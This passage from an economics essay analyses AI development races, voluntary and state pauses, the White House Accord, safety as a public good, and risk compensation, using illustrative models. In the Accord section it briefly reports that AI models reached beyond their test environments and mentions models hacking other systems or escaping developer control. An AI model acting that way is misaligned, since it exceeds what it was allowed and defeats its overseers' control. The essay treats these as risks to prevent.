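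The common rule also nearly halts capability research. Labs can finish in 69 months with 0.06 percent of their computing power only because Gan assumes that this power doubles every six months. By the end it has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than a lab's entire computing power at the start. If investors bought fewer chips because progress had slowed, labs would take much longer to finish under the same rule. If a common rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the best one would give a 30-month period and a 47 percent risk.

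Above all, the rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, not social welfare. Gan leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. Counting patients who need new treatments would favour finishing sooner, while counting the people a catastrophe would kill would favour more caution. A government therefore cannot use the 69-month figure to decide how long to make people wait for better AI.

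### One lab's restraint and open publication

In Gan's model, when one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds every lab. Most of this reduction comes directly from the lab that slows. Gan assigns each lab a third of the industry's hazard, so the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals did not respond. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

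Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by 0.25 percent, but a lab that wants the prize would accept the delay only for a reduction of 8.3 percent. Gan's result is less hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because his model leaves out retaliation. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so breaking a pledge does not provoke rivals into speeding up. Companies that could see each other's research could react within months, so Gan's result is much stronger for secret violations than for visible ones.

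In his model, complete openness would slow labs down even without a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would move all the labs forward. With three labs, each lab's work would bring one third of the industry's gain from arriving sooner and one third of its added hazard. Because the gain and the hazard shrink in the same proportion, each lab would face the same trade-off as the industry, and all would slow to the common rule's pace.

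Real publication falls short of this. A delay before release gives the publisher a head start, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read the results. Gan also assumes the danger is AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Criminals and hostile governments could use published methods, and the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of a slower race. Publishing only safety research avoids much of this problem, but developers would still compete on capability.

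### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments.

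Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. It also establishes no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and left open the possibility of the measures becoming law.

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. It could still reduce risk if audits made companies work harder on safety. In his model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If a common rule also limited speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel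 about 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, outside auditors could also help companies slow down together by exposing secret progress. But Gan notes that the Accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results. A company may therefore learn nothing about its rivals from them. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this unless the law also required disclosure.

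A stronger agreement might conflict with competition law, because rivals that jointly delay new products can look like a cartel. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The US Justice Department already weighs benefits against harm to competition when it assesses qualifying joint research and standard-setting. But a slowdown would limit what customers can buy, so companies would probably want explicit legal permission before agreeing to one.

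### Could states agree to pause?

At the signing ceremony, Trump described AI as a contest with China and said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS. Many people who oppose a pause share this view and conclude that each country will race regardless of what the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if a loss of control would be bad enough. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

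In one model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races against one that pauses is more likely to win, but a win by a state that raced carries a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe for both, while a win by a state that paused carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is 1 if the winner takes everything.

Let q be the risk from racing, and let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The parameter σ measures technological uncertainty. When it is high, a lead or a cut corner does less to decide the winner. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

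C ≥ (W/q)(1 − exp(−q/σ))L − 1

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ ((1 − q)W/q)(exp(q/σ) − 1)L − 1

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these minimum costs of catastrophe.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

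In the first row, both states race if the cost is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values, either outcome is stable, so which one occurs depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh find much the same three regions for firms.

When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and its rival races. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.2, and the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If the harm from a catastrophe is 1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because it sees a chance to overtake. The rival then wins about 44 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 6.6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. The rival would join the pause only if the harm were at least 1.6. A wider lead raises that threshold, so limits on chip exports could make the leader more willing to pause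 and its rival less willing.

The case for a moratorium is easier to make in this model than in reality, because the only downside to pausing in the model is a lower chance of winning. If both states pause, they have the same odds of developing superintelligence as if both race, but without any risk or lost years. The model therefore bears on whether states would keep to a moratorium, but not on whether people would be better off under one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that each state moves only once and that the paper has not been peer reviewed.

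They also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing opinion polls, the international declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers the cost high enough to pause. Trump added at the signing that there would probably be no second place, which in the model means W is close to 1.

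### Making restraint safer than racing

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from the usual argument for racing. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The paper disputes two of these numbers. It lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, partly because faster progress leaves less time to study each generation of AI, and partly because a country that fears permanent domination might start a war to prevent it. It also lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the loser may be able to steal the winner's leading model or sabotage the winner's data centres before being dominated.

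Holding back now pays as much as racing if the other side also holds back. But racing earns 1 instead of 0 if the other side races, so it is still the better choice if there is any chance of that happening, and the change in payoffs is not enough to support restraint. If racing while the other side holds back paid only 2, because of sanctions or the threat of sabotage, holding back would be better as long as the other side's chance of racing was below one half.

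The paper therefore recommends cooperation. It also considers deterrence, including a proposal that states threaten to disable each other's superintelligence projects. Such threats could lead to war, and they could buy time but probably not a permanent halt, because algorithms and chips would keep improving. The paper also warns that racing to beat a rival can create that rival. In 2025 it judged that the US and China were not yet in a full race, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries.

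What rivals know about each other also affects how much risk they take. Emery and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, where uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason the US put speed before safety. But openness can raise the risk, as noted earlier, if rivals learn that they are closely matched. Emery and colleagues also find that races are more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Weaker competitors cut more corners, and each side relies on the other's precautions. An agreement can avoid part of the information problem if inspectors report whether a country has broken the limits without revealing how capable its best system is.

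### How long a verified pause could last

A country that pauses needs time to respond if its rival secretly continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six.

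A joint pause gradually removes this protection. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project can close the same gap faster. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader must then inspect more closely to discover cheating in time, and eventually the burden of inspection outweighs what a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months.

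Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement from the start. If both countries did verified safety research during the pause, it could last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be worth more and cheating would be less attractive. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and on the same kind of scenario inputs as Gan's study of labs, so they should not guide the length of a real treaty. But they show that a pause can become unstable even if neither country has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

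Rivals have less time to respond when they are closer in computing power. If the follower matched the leader's computing power but was still six months behind, it could catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Because growth in computing power shortens the response time, a treaty that also limited new chips should last longer than one that restricted only how chips are used.

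## Safety as a public good, and where the comparison fails

A government can try to increase the supply of safety instead of limiting how fast developers go. The main economic argument for doing so is that safety is a public good. A developer pays the whole cost of its safety research but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors, so it does less of it than people would choose if they could decide together. Countries have the same reason to leave the work to others.

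Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, applies this argument to human survival in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He adds that most of the people with something to lose are not yet born, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters, because nobody sees the ones that didn't happen. Smaller harms raise a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and many of these harms fall on people outside the company, such as the victims of fake intimate images.

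### The right amount for three developers

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should buy. If MB is the benefit that one person gets from one more unit and MC is the cost of that unit, the right amount is where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Everyone can use the same unit of a public good, so its total benefit is the sum of the benefits to each person, whereas a sandwich benefits only the person who eats it.

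Suppose three developers can fund safety projects that cost $60 million each and publish the results. The first project is worth $90 million to each developer, because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Every later project is worth $10 million less to each developer than the one before. A developer acting alone would fund at most four projects, since the fourth is worth $60 million to it and the fifth only $50 million. By Samuelson's condition, the three together should fund eight, because the eighth is worth $20 million to each, or $60 million in total.

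Eight projects would bring the developers a combined net gain of $840 million, compared with $660 million from four. Even four may not happen, because each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay. A developer that paid for all four would gain $60 million after costs, while its two rivals would gain $300 million each without paying. The total should also include benefits to the public. The ninth project is worth only $30 million to the developers, but it should go ahead if it is worth at least another $30 million to everyone else.

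### Barrett's five types

Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five types in his book *Why Cooperate?*, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied his scheme to advanced AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, does the same with three of the types. Neither source assigns any part of AI safety to coordination, so the table's entry for that type is only a suggestion.

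| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Methods for controlling very capable AI |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Basic safeguards and monitoring wherever people develop or use AI |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Widely used standards for assessing safety |
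| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing, and not seizing AI's benefits for one country |
| Coordination | Everyone doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | A common format for reporting incidents |

If three countries make efforts of 1, 4 and 7, the supply is 7 under single best effort, 12 under aggregate effort and 1 under weakest link. A grant to the country at 7 would not increase the supply of a weakest-link good, nor would a small grant to the country at 1 increase the supply of a single-best-effort good.

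AI Impacts is fairly optimistic about finding a way to control advanced AI, because one country could do it alone and would have good reason to try, just as one country could pay to deflect an asteroid. It considers restraint much harder, because each government would be tempted to race or to keep the benefits for itself. The best precedent it offers is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no country has broken since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage. It was considering a world in which governments lead AI development, but companies lead it now.

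However, finding a control method does not ensure that developers will use it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that makes any model safe but also 10 percent slower. One laboratory was enough to find the method, but everyone is safe only if every developer accepts the slower model. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer determines the risk for all. The optimism about single best effort is therefore justified only if the method's drawbacks are small enough for even the least willing developer to accept.

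### Doing less as a way to supply safety

No country creates the asteroids that threaten it, so doing nothing about them leaves the danger unchanged. AI developers, by contrast, create much of the danger that their safety work reduces, so they can also reduce it by developing less. Leigh models extinction risk as a function of dangerous capability and defensive capacity, so society can lower the risk by limiting dangerous capability or by building defensive capacity.

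Safety work and limits on AI's capability or use can substitute for each other. In Trammell's *Notes on Risk Compensation* (2024), the chance that AI causes no catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work and C is how capable or widely used the AI is, measured by its value to the developer. If C is 1 and S is 4, the risk of catastrophe is 22 percent. Either doubling S or halving C lowers it to 12 percent, so a planner should choose whichever costs less. Applying Samuelson's condition only to safety projects leaves out the option of reducing C.

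If a government subsidizes developers for each safety project, it may attract a company that would otherwise have stayed out of the business, and one more developer can mean more danger. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a global public good could spread responsibility too thinly, when a few companies and countries have most of the power to make AI safe.

Society also needs more safety work as AI becomes more capable. A method for controlling last year's model may fail on a more capable one, whereas a lighthouse built for last year's ships still works for this year's. Suppose capability (C) doubles every year while safety work (S) grows by 50 percent. C/S then grows by a third each year, and under Trammell's formula a risk of 5 percent rises to 19 percent after five years, even though safety work has grown more than sevenfold. To keep the risk constant, either safety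 work must also double every year or capability growth must slow to 50 percent a year.

### Safety and speed compete for the same resources

The example with three developers assumed a safety project costs a developer only $60 million. But the engineers and chips it uses could have improved the developer's next model or let it release the model sooner. If each project also costs the developer $20 million in profit from customers who go to a rival, it will fund only projects worth at least $80 million to it, so it funds two instead of four.

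If those customers are just as well off with the rival, the right number is still eight, because the rival gains the $20 million that the developer loses. The market therefore falls further short of eight than it would from free-riding alone. A rule requiring all three developers to move the same number of engineers would remove the extra cost, because none would lose customers to the others.

The effects of subsidies are also harder to predict for AI safety. Cheaper cement usually leads a country to build more sea walls, but Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power may lead AI developers to provide more safety or less, depending on whether the extra computing power improves safety faster than performance. They also find that it is often better to subsidise the developer that worries less about disaster, because a more worried rival gives up less safety to keep up. This may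 seem to reward carelessness, and it requires knowing how each company would react to a stronger competitor.

### When one developer's safety encourages another's

With an ordinary public good, one contribution tends to replace another. If a government spends $120 million on the first two of the safety projects described above, the next two are worth $70 million and $60 million to a developer, and the one after that is not worth its cost. A developer that would have funded four projects now funds two, so the total stays at four and the government's spending adds no safety.

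In a race, the opposite can happen, because a developer whose rival slows down has less need to hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from people playing a simplified AI race. Players chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. These results suggest that careful behaviour can spread, but that a developer whose caution leaves it far behind may soon stop being careful. An experimental game is only weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

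Both effects can occur at the same time. A published finding replaces research that another developer would have done, while extra testing before a launch slows only the developer that does it and so reduces the pressure on rivals. Public research money is therefore most useful for work that no company would have paid for.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety is closer to a private good. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for extra safety training. Tsoy covers only such lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

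Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. His profit formula can show why. Suppose two agencies sell similar services and earn $100 million each. Safety training would cost an agency $30 million and cut its other costs by a tenth, because the agency would have fewer accidents to pay for.

| Who has the safety training | First agency's profit before training costs | Second agency's profit before training costs |
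|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $100 million |
| Only the first | $136 million | $87 million |
| Both | $121 million | $121 million |

The first agency gains $6 million by paying for the training, partly at its rival's expense. The second then does better by paying too, which leaves it with $91 million after training costs instead of $87 million. Both end up with $91 million, less than they started with, but their customers get a safer service.

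Now suppose the first agency has to publish its method, so that its rival can use it for free. It would spend $30 million to gain $21 million, so it wouldn't fund the work. Together, the agencies would gain $42 million, so they should share the cost. Whether a training method is a competitive advantage or a public good depends on whether the firm can keep it to itself. If a government required companies to share all their safety methods, companies could therefore develop fewer of the methods they now develop to win customers. Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar concern about expecting companies to pay for advances alone and then share them.

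The company that provides the underlying model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider bargains with each firm over the price and gets only part of the value it creates, so Tsoy finds that it may invest too little. In his analysis, a minimum safety standard would raise investment, but a strict one would reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

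A good reputation can give AI developers a similar reason to invest in safety, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, and over the long term it may outweigh the pressure to release early. The report also says there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market at the time. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes and for harms to people who are not customers.

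### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety work often needs advanced AI or helps to produce it. Better methods for seeing how a model reaches its answers could help people catch dangerous behaviour and also help engineers build a stronger model. Countries may therefore refuse to share safety research for fear of helping a rival, and companies can describe ordinary product improvements as safety work.

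The problem is smaller for some kinds of work. Blomquist and colleagues list tools that detect harmful content, testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms as fairly easy to separate from capabilities. They consider this much harder for research on alignment, making models more reliable and supervising very capable systems. The distinction is imperfect, since engineers can also use a better test to find what to improve.

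By Trammell's formula, a finding that raises S by 20 percent reduces the risk if it raises C by 10 percent, but increases the risk if it raises C by 30 percent. A finding can raise C even if it contains no new idea about capabilities. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. It makes AI more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

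### Risk compensation between competitors

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. This is called *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky step less dangerous. It differs from the crowding out described above, where a developer does less safety work because someone else is doing it.

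Competition can make risk compensation stronger. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model of this. Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve. Companies can then keep the same performance at a lower risk, or use some of the improvement to increase performance and beat their rivals.

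Suppose two companies each have a product with a performance score of 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A new, free method can either cut the risk to 5 percent at the same score or raise the score to 120 at the same risk. If one company raises its score to 120, the other may lose its customers unless it does the same. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage and the risk is still 10 percent, though customers benefit from better products.

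Risk compensation stops when companies can't push performance any further. If a shortage of chips limits the score to 105, and risk rises evenly between 100 and 120, the breakthrough reduces the risk from 10 to about 6 percent. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the web app, calls such a limit the performance boundary. Small safety improvements may do little until companies reach this boundary, but after that, further improvements reduce the risk. The group suggests that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already getting as much performance as they can. It notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit.

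### How free safety knowledge can raise the total risk

Risk compensation can occur even when a developer has no rival. Suppose a developer has a model that would earn it $20 billion if safe but cost it $100 billion if it caused a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, so releasing the model has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −$16 billion, and the developer doesn't release it. Researchers then publish a free method that cuts the risk to 10 percent. Releasing the model is now worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 billion, so the developer releases it. By making release profitable in expectation, the safety method has raised the risk to the world from zero to 10 percent.

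Trammell compares this to early aeroplanes. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer planes would crash than do now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash.

In his general model, a developer chooses C to maximise

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and k is what life without the AI is worth to it. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. The resulting chance of catastrophe is

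1 − exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is zero, the risk is 63 percent however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, the risk rises with safety work, S, because capability, C, grows by a larger proportion. For example, if k is 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 triples C from 1 to 3.

That would continue indefinitely if there were no limit to C. But C usually has a limit, beyond which a more capable system would not be worth building even if it were perfectly safe. The table puts this limit at 3 and keeps k at 1. The last column assumes that society has more to lose than the developer, and values life without AI at 5 instead of 1. All these numbers are invented.

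| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to the developer | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 17% | 3.3 | 6.6 |

In this model, extra safety work raises the risk when two conditions hold: the developer prefers life without the AI to a catastrophe, and fear of a catastrophe is keeping capability below its limit. Once capability has reached the limit, more safety work always reduces the risk.

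A higher risk does not always mean lower welfare. The developer's expected value rises in every row, because it could have kept C the same and enjoyed the lower risk, and it would choose more capability only if it expected to do even better. So if the developer valued everything as society does, free safety knowledge could not reduce social welfare, even when it raised the risk. Society loses in the second and third rows because the developer ignores most of what a catastrophe would destroy. Society is better off than at the start only when S is above about 6.4.

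### How likely such a reversal is

Trammell takes no position on whether risk compensation is a large problem for AI. He thinks it is usually only partial, because most attempts to make things safer seem to work when researchers measure them. He writes that many studies have found little or no risk compensation, although the evidence for it is strong in stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. He doubts that the studies settle the matter, because drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, and because people would surely drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

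One reader of Trammell's notes objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so safety work could not make them less cautious. Trammell largely agreed that this was true in 2024, but he expected developers to show more restraint once their systems offered enormous benefits and carried large risks. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 suggests this has begun. Risk compensation may therefore matter more now than when he wrote.

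Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice. In the competitive model, it requires a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins. Trammell's model has a single developer and so needs no such rule, but its result depends heavily on the form of its survival formula. The threshold case, in which a finding leads a developer to release a dangerous model it had been holding back, is the most convincing because it can raise the risk under almost any formula. Partial compensation is more plausible for routine improvements to models that developers would have released anyway.

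Overconfidence increases the risk. If S is 2 and k is 1, but the developer believes that S is 4, it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the risk rises from 39 to 78 percent. Tests that show how dangerous a model is can correct this mistake without making the model safer to deploy. The same reader argued that much technical safety work already has this effect, because it gives people a shared understanding of the risks, making one unusually optimistic developer less likely to proceed.

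### Pollution control as a closer comparison

A published safety finding is still a public good despite these objections. But the danger from AI is more like pollution, a *public bad* that some people create and everyone suffers. The *International AI Safety Report* also makes this comparison.

Pollution control matches AI safety on most of the points where an ordinary public good does not. A factory can cut its smoke by installing a filter or by producing less. Money spent on a filter cannot buy another machine, and the factory needs more filtering as it grows. Some measures pay for themselves by saving fuel. A cheaper filter may lead the factory to expand so much that total smoke rises.

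Samuelson's condition applies to pollution with a small change. Society should reduce pollution until the total harm to everyone from one more unit equals the cost of the cheapest way to prevent it. The cheapest way could be a filter, a cleaner process or lower output. A charge on smoke encourages the factory to find the cheapest combination of these, while a subsidy for filters encourages only filters.

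The comparison with pollution also has limits. Unlike smoke, the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe cannot be measured directly. Being first may win an AI developer a whole market, whereas a factory usually gains no such advantage by being the first to pollute. Since an AI developer could not pay for a global catastrophe afterwards, any charge would have to come in advance.

### Which policies still make sense

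The case for publicly funding safety research holds up best against the objections. The standard reasons, given in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, are that much of the cost comes at the start and many of the benefits go to people who did not pay. Governments should usually begin with research that can be separated from capabilities work and that companies would not have funded themselves. Where safety and capability research overlap, Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or sharing only some of the details.

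Companies could also fund such research together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that if a government required AI developers to buy insurance from a company they jointly owned, it would in effect make them join a shared research venture. In the example with three developers, splitting the cost of eight projects equally would cost each developer $160 million and bring it $440 million in benefits.

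The case for paying developers for safety in general is much weaker, because they could then move their own money from safety to speed. A government would at least have to check each developer's total safety work, and even then the payments might attract new entrants. Minimum standards avoid this problem, and they suit cases where overall protection depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. Some countries would need help to meet the standards.

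Free safety research also works better alongside a limit on capability. In the table's example, society would do best if nobody deployed the AI until S reached 5. The limit on C should then rise one for one with S, up to 3, the most the developer would ever want. With this limit, more safety work never reduces social welfare, because the developer can no longer use it to take risks that society would reject. The limit has to rise as safety improves, or it would eventually hold back AI worth having. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit follows the same principle. A real regulator would have to estimate S, and the right level of spending on safety would depend on how the regulator valued the lives at risk.

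Who should pay also depends on which comparison we use. If safety is a public good, everyone who benefits has a reason to contribute, including countries that develop no advanced AI. If the danger is a form of pollution, the companies that create it and the countries that host them should pay. Blomquist and colleagues report that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own progress, much as they once feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising. General taxation is a reasonable way to fund research that protects people from dangers of every kind, but it makes more sense to charge developers for the extra precautions their own models require, since they can avoid that cost by building something less dangerous.

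## Second-best results: when added costs or delays lower welfare

Charging AI developers for the danger they create would correct one market failure but leave several others in place. Economists have known since the 1950s that such a partial correction can make people worse off.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out this theorem of the second best in 1956. Gradoz (2025) writes in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* that Lancaster illustrated it with three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can reform, and a monopoly that the government regulates. If the unreformable monopoly did not exist, the regulator should set the regulated price at the cost of producing one more unit, but that monopoly's presence generally raises the best regulated price.

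Suppose a train ride and a bus ride each cost $1 to provide, but the train company charges $2 and nobody can stop it. If the government sets the bus fare at $1, a passenger who would get 60 cents more value from the train still takes the bus, which wastes 60 cents. A higher bus fare prevents some of this waste, but it also keeps some people at home, so the best fare usually lies between $1 and $2.

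*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay critical of the theory, notes that when a market has two or more failures, removing one may not help and adding another may even help. This result alone is therefore not an argument against restraining AI, but anyone who recommends or opposes a restraint also has to estimate the market's other failures.

### Three failures that pull apart

Developers ignore harm to other people, and part of what they gain by speeding up comes at their rivals' expense. These two failures push them to move too fast. But developers also capture only part of the benefit they create, which pushes them to move too slowly. Customers often value a product at more than its price, and other firms learn from new discoveries for free.

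Suppose one more unit of speed causes $5 billion of harm that developers don't count, takes $3 billion from rivals, and creates $10 billion of benefit that developers can't capture. Left alone, developers speed up until another unit would bring them no more profit. One more unit would then raise welfare by $2 billion (10 − 5 − 3). Development is therefore too slow, and a tax on speed would lower welfare by slowing it further.

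Call the uncounted harm H, the gain taken from rivals R and the uncaptured benefit B. If each $1 billion of tax per unit slows development by one unit, a tax of t changes welfare by

(H + R − B)t − t²/2

The last term appears because each further unit of slowing gives up more profitable work than the one before.

| Tax per unit of speed | Change in welfare if B = 10 | Change in welfare if B = 4 |
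|---|---|---|
| −2 (a subsidy) | +2 | −10 |
| 2 | −6 | +6 |
| 4 | −16 | +8 |
| 5 (equal to H) | −22.5 | +7.5 |
| 8 (equal to H + R) | −48 | 0 |

If B is 10, the textbook tax of 5, equal to the uncounted harm, lowers welfare by $22.5 billion. If B is 4, the same tax raises welfare by $7.5 billion. A tax of 4 would be slightly better, and any tax above 8 would be worse than no tax. A tax raises welfare if it is less than 2(H + R − B). The last column would be the same if B stayed at 10 and the uncounted harm were 11 instead of 5.

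These numbers are invented, and the real ones surely differ between activities. Putting an existing model into hospitals may create large uncaptured benefits and little danger, while training a system that could escape its developer's control may create little uncaptured benefit and large danger. A uniform tax on speed treats both alike, which is one reason sector-specific rules can do better. A government could also address the failures separately, such as by paying for medical uses of AI and taxing dangerous research.

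### Taxing a firm with market power

According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, the economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that making firms pay for all the harm they cause is justified only in "situations of competition". A firm with market power already keeps its price high by selling too little, and a tax makes it sell even less.

Suppose a single company sells an AI service that costs it $20 a month per user. At a monthly price of P dollars, (100 − P) million people subscribe. The company earns most by charging $60, so it has 40 million users. If each user causes $20 a month of harm to other people, the right number of users is 60 million, because the last of them would pay $40, just enough to cover the cost and the harm. A corrective tax of $20 a month per user raises the price to $70 and cuts the number of users to 30 million.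 Welfare falls from $1.6 billion a month to $1.35 billion.

The case for the tax is stronger when the harm is greater. If each user causes $40 of harm, the monopoly price already limits use to the level that maximizes welfare, and any tax lowers welfare. If each user causes $60 of harm, a $60 tax raises welfare from zero to $150 million a month, though a $40 tax would raise it more. A tax equal to the harm is better than no tax only if the harm is above about $53 per user.

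Economists disagree about how often this matters. Oates and Strassmann (1984), cited in Microeconomic Insights, argued that the gains from corrective taxes probably dwarf the losses from market power. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that such a tax can still be useful under monopoly if the market-power distortion is small. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied carbon pricing in the US cement industry. They found welfare losses when firms paid for all the harm from their emissions, partly because of market power and partly because production moved to foreign competitors who paid nothing. Policies designed to limit both problems could raise welfare.

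Buchanan's objection is reasonable for everyday harms from an AI service with few competitors. It is weaker for companies that sell below cost to win customers, since they are not holding back sales. It is also weak for catastrophic risk, because the harm from a catastrophe could be far greater than what customers would lose from a higher price.

### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

A tax on computing power, or "compute", would be simpler to administer than a tax on danger. Jensen and colleagues examine its effect on safety. Leaving out constants, a developer's performance, p, and safety, s, in their model are

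p = X_p^β

s = X_s^α / p^θ

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute for performance and safety, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work produces results. A higher θ means better performance makes safety harder to achieve. s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

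θβ > α

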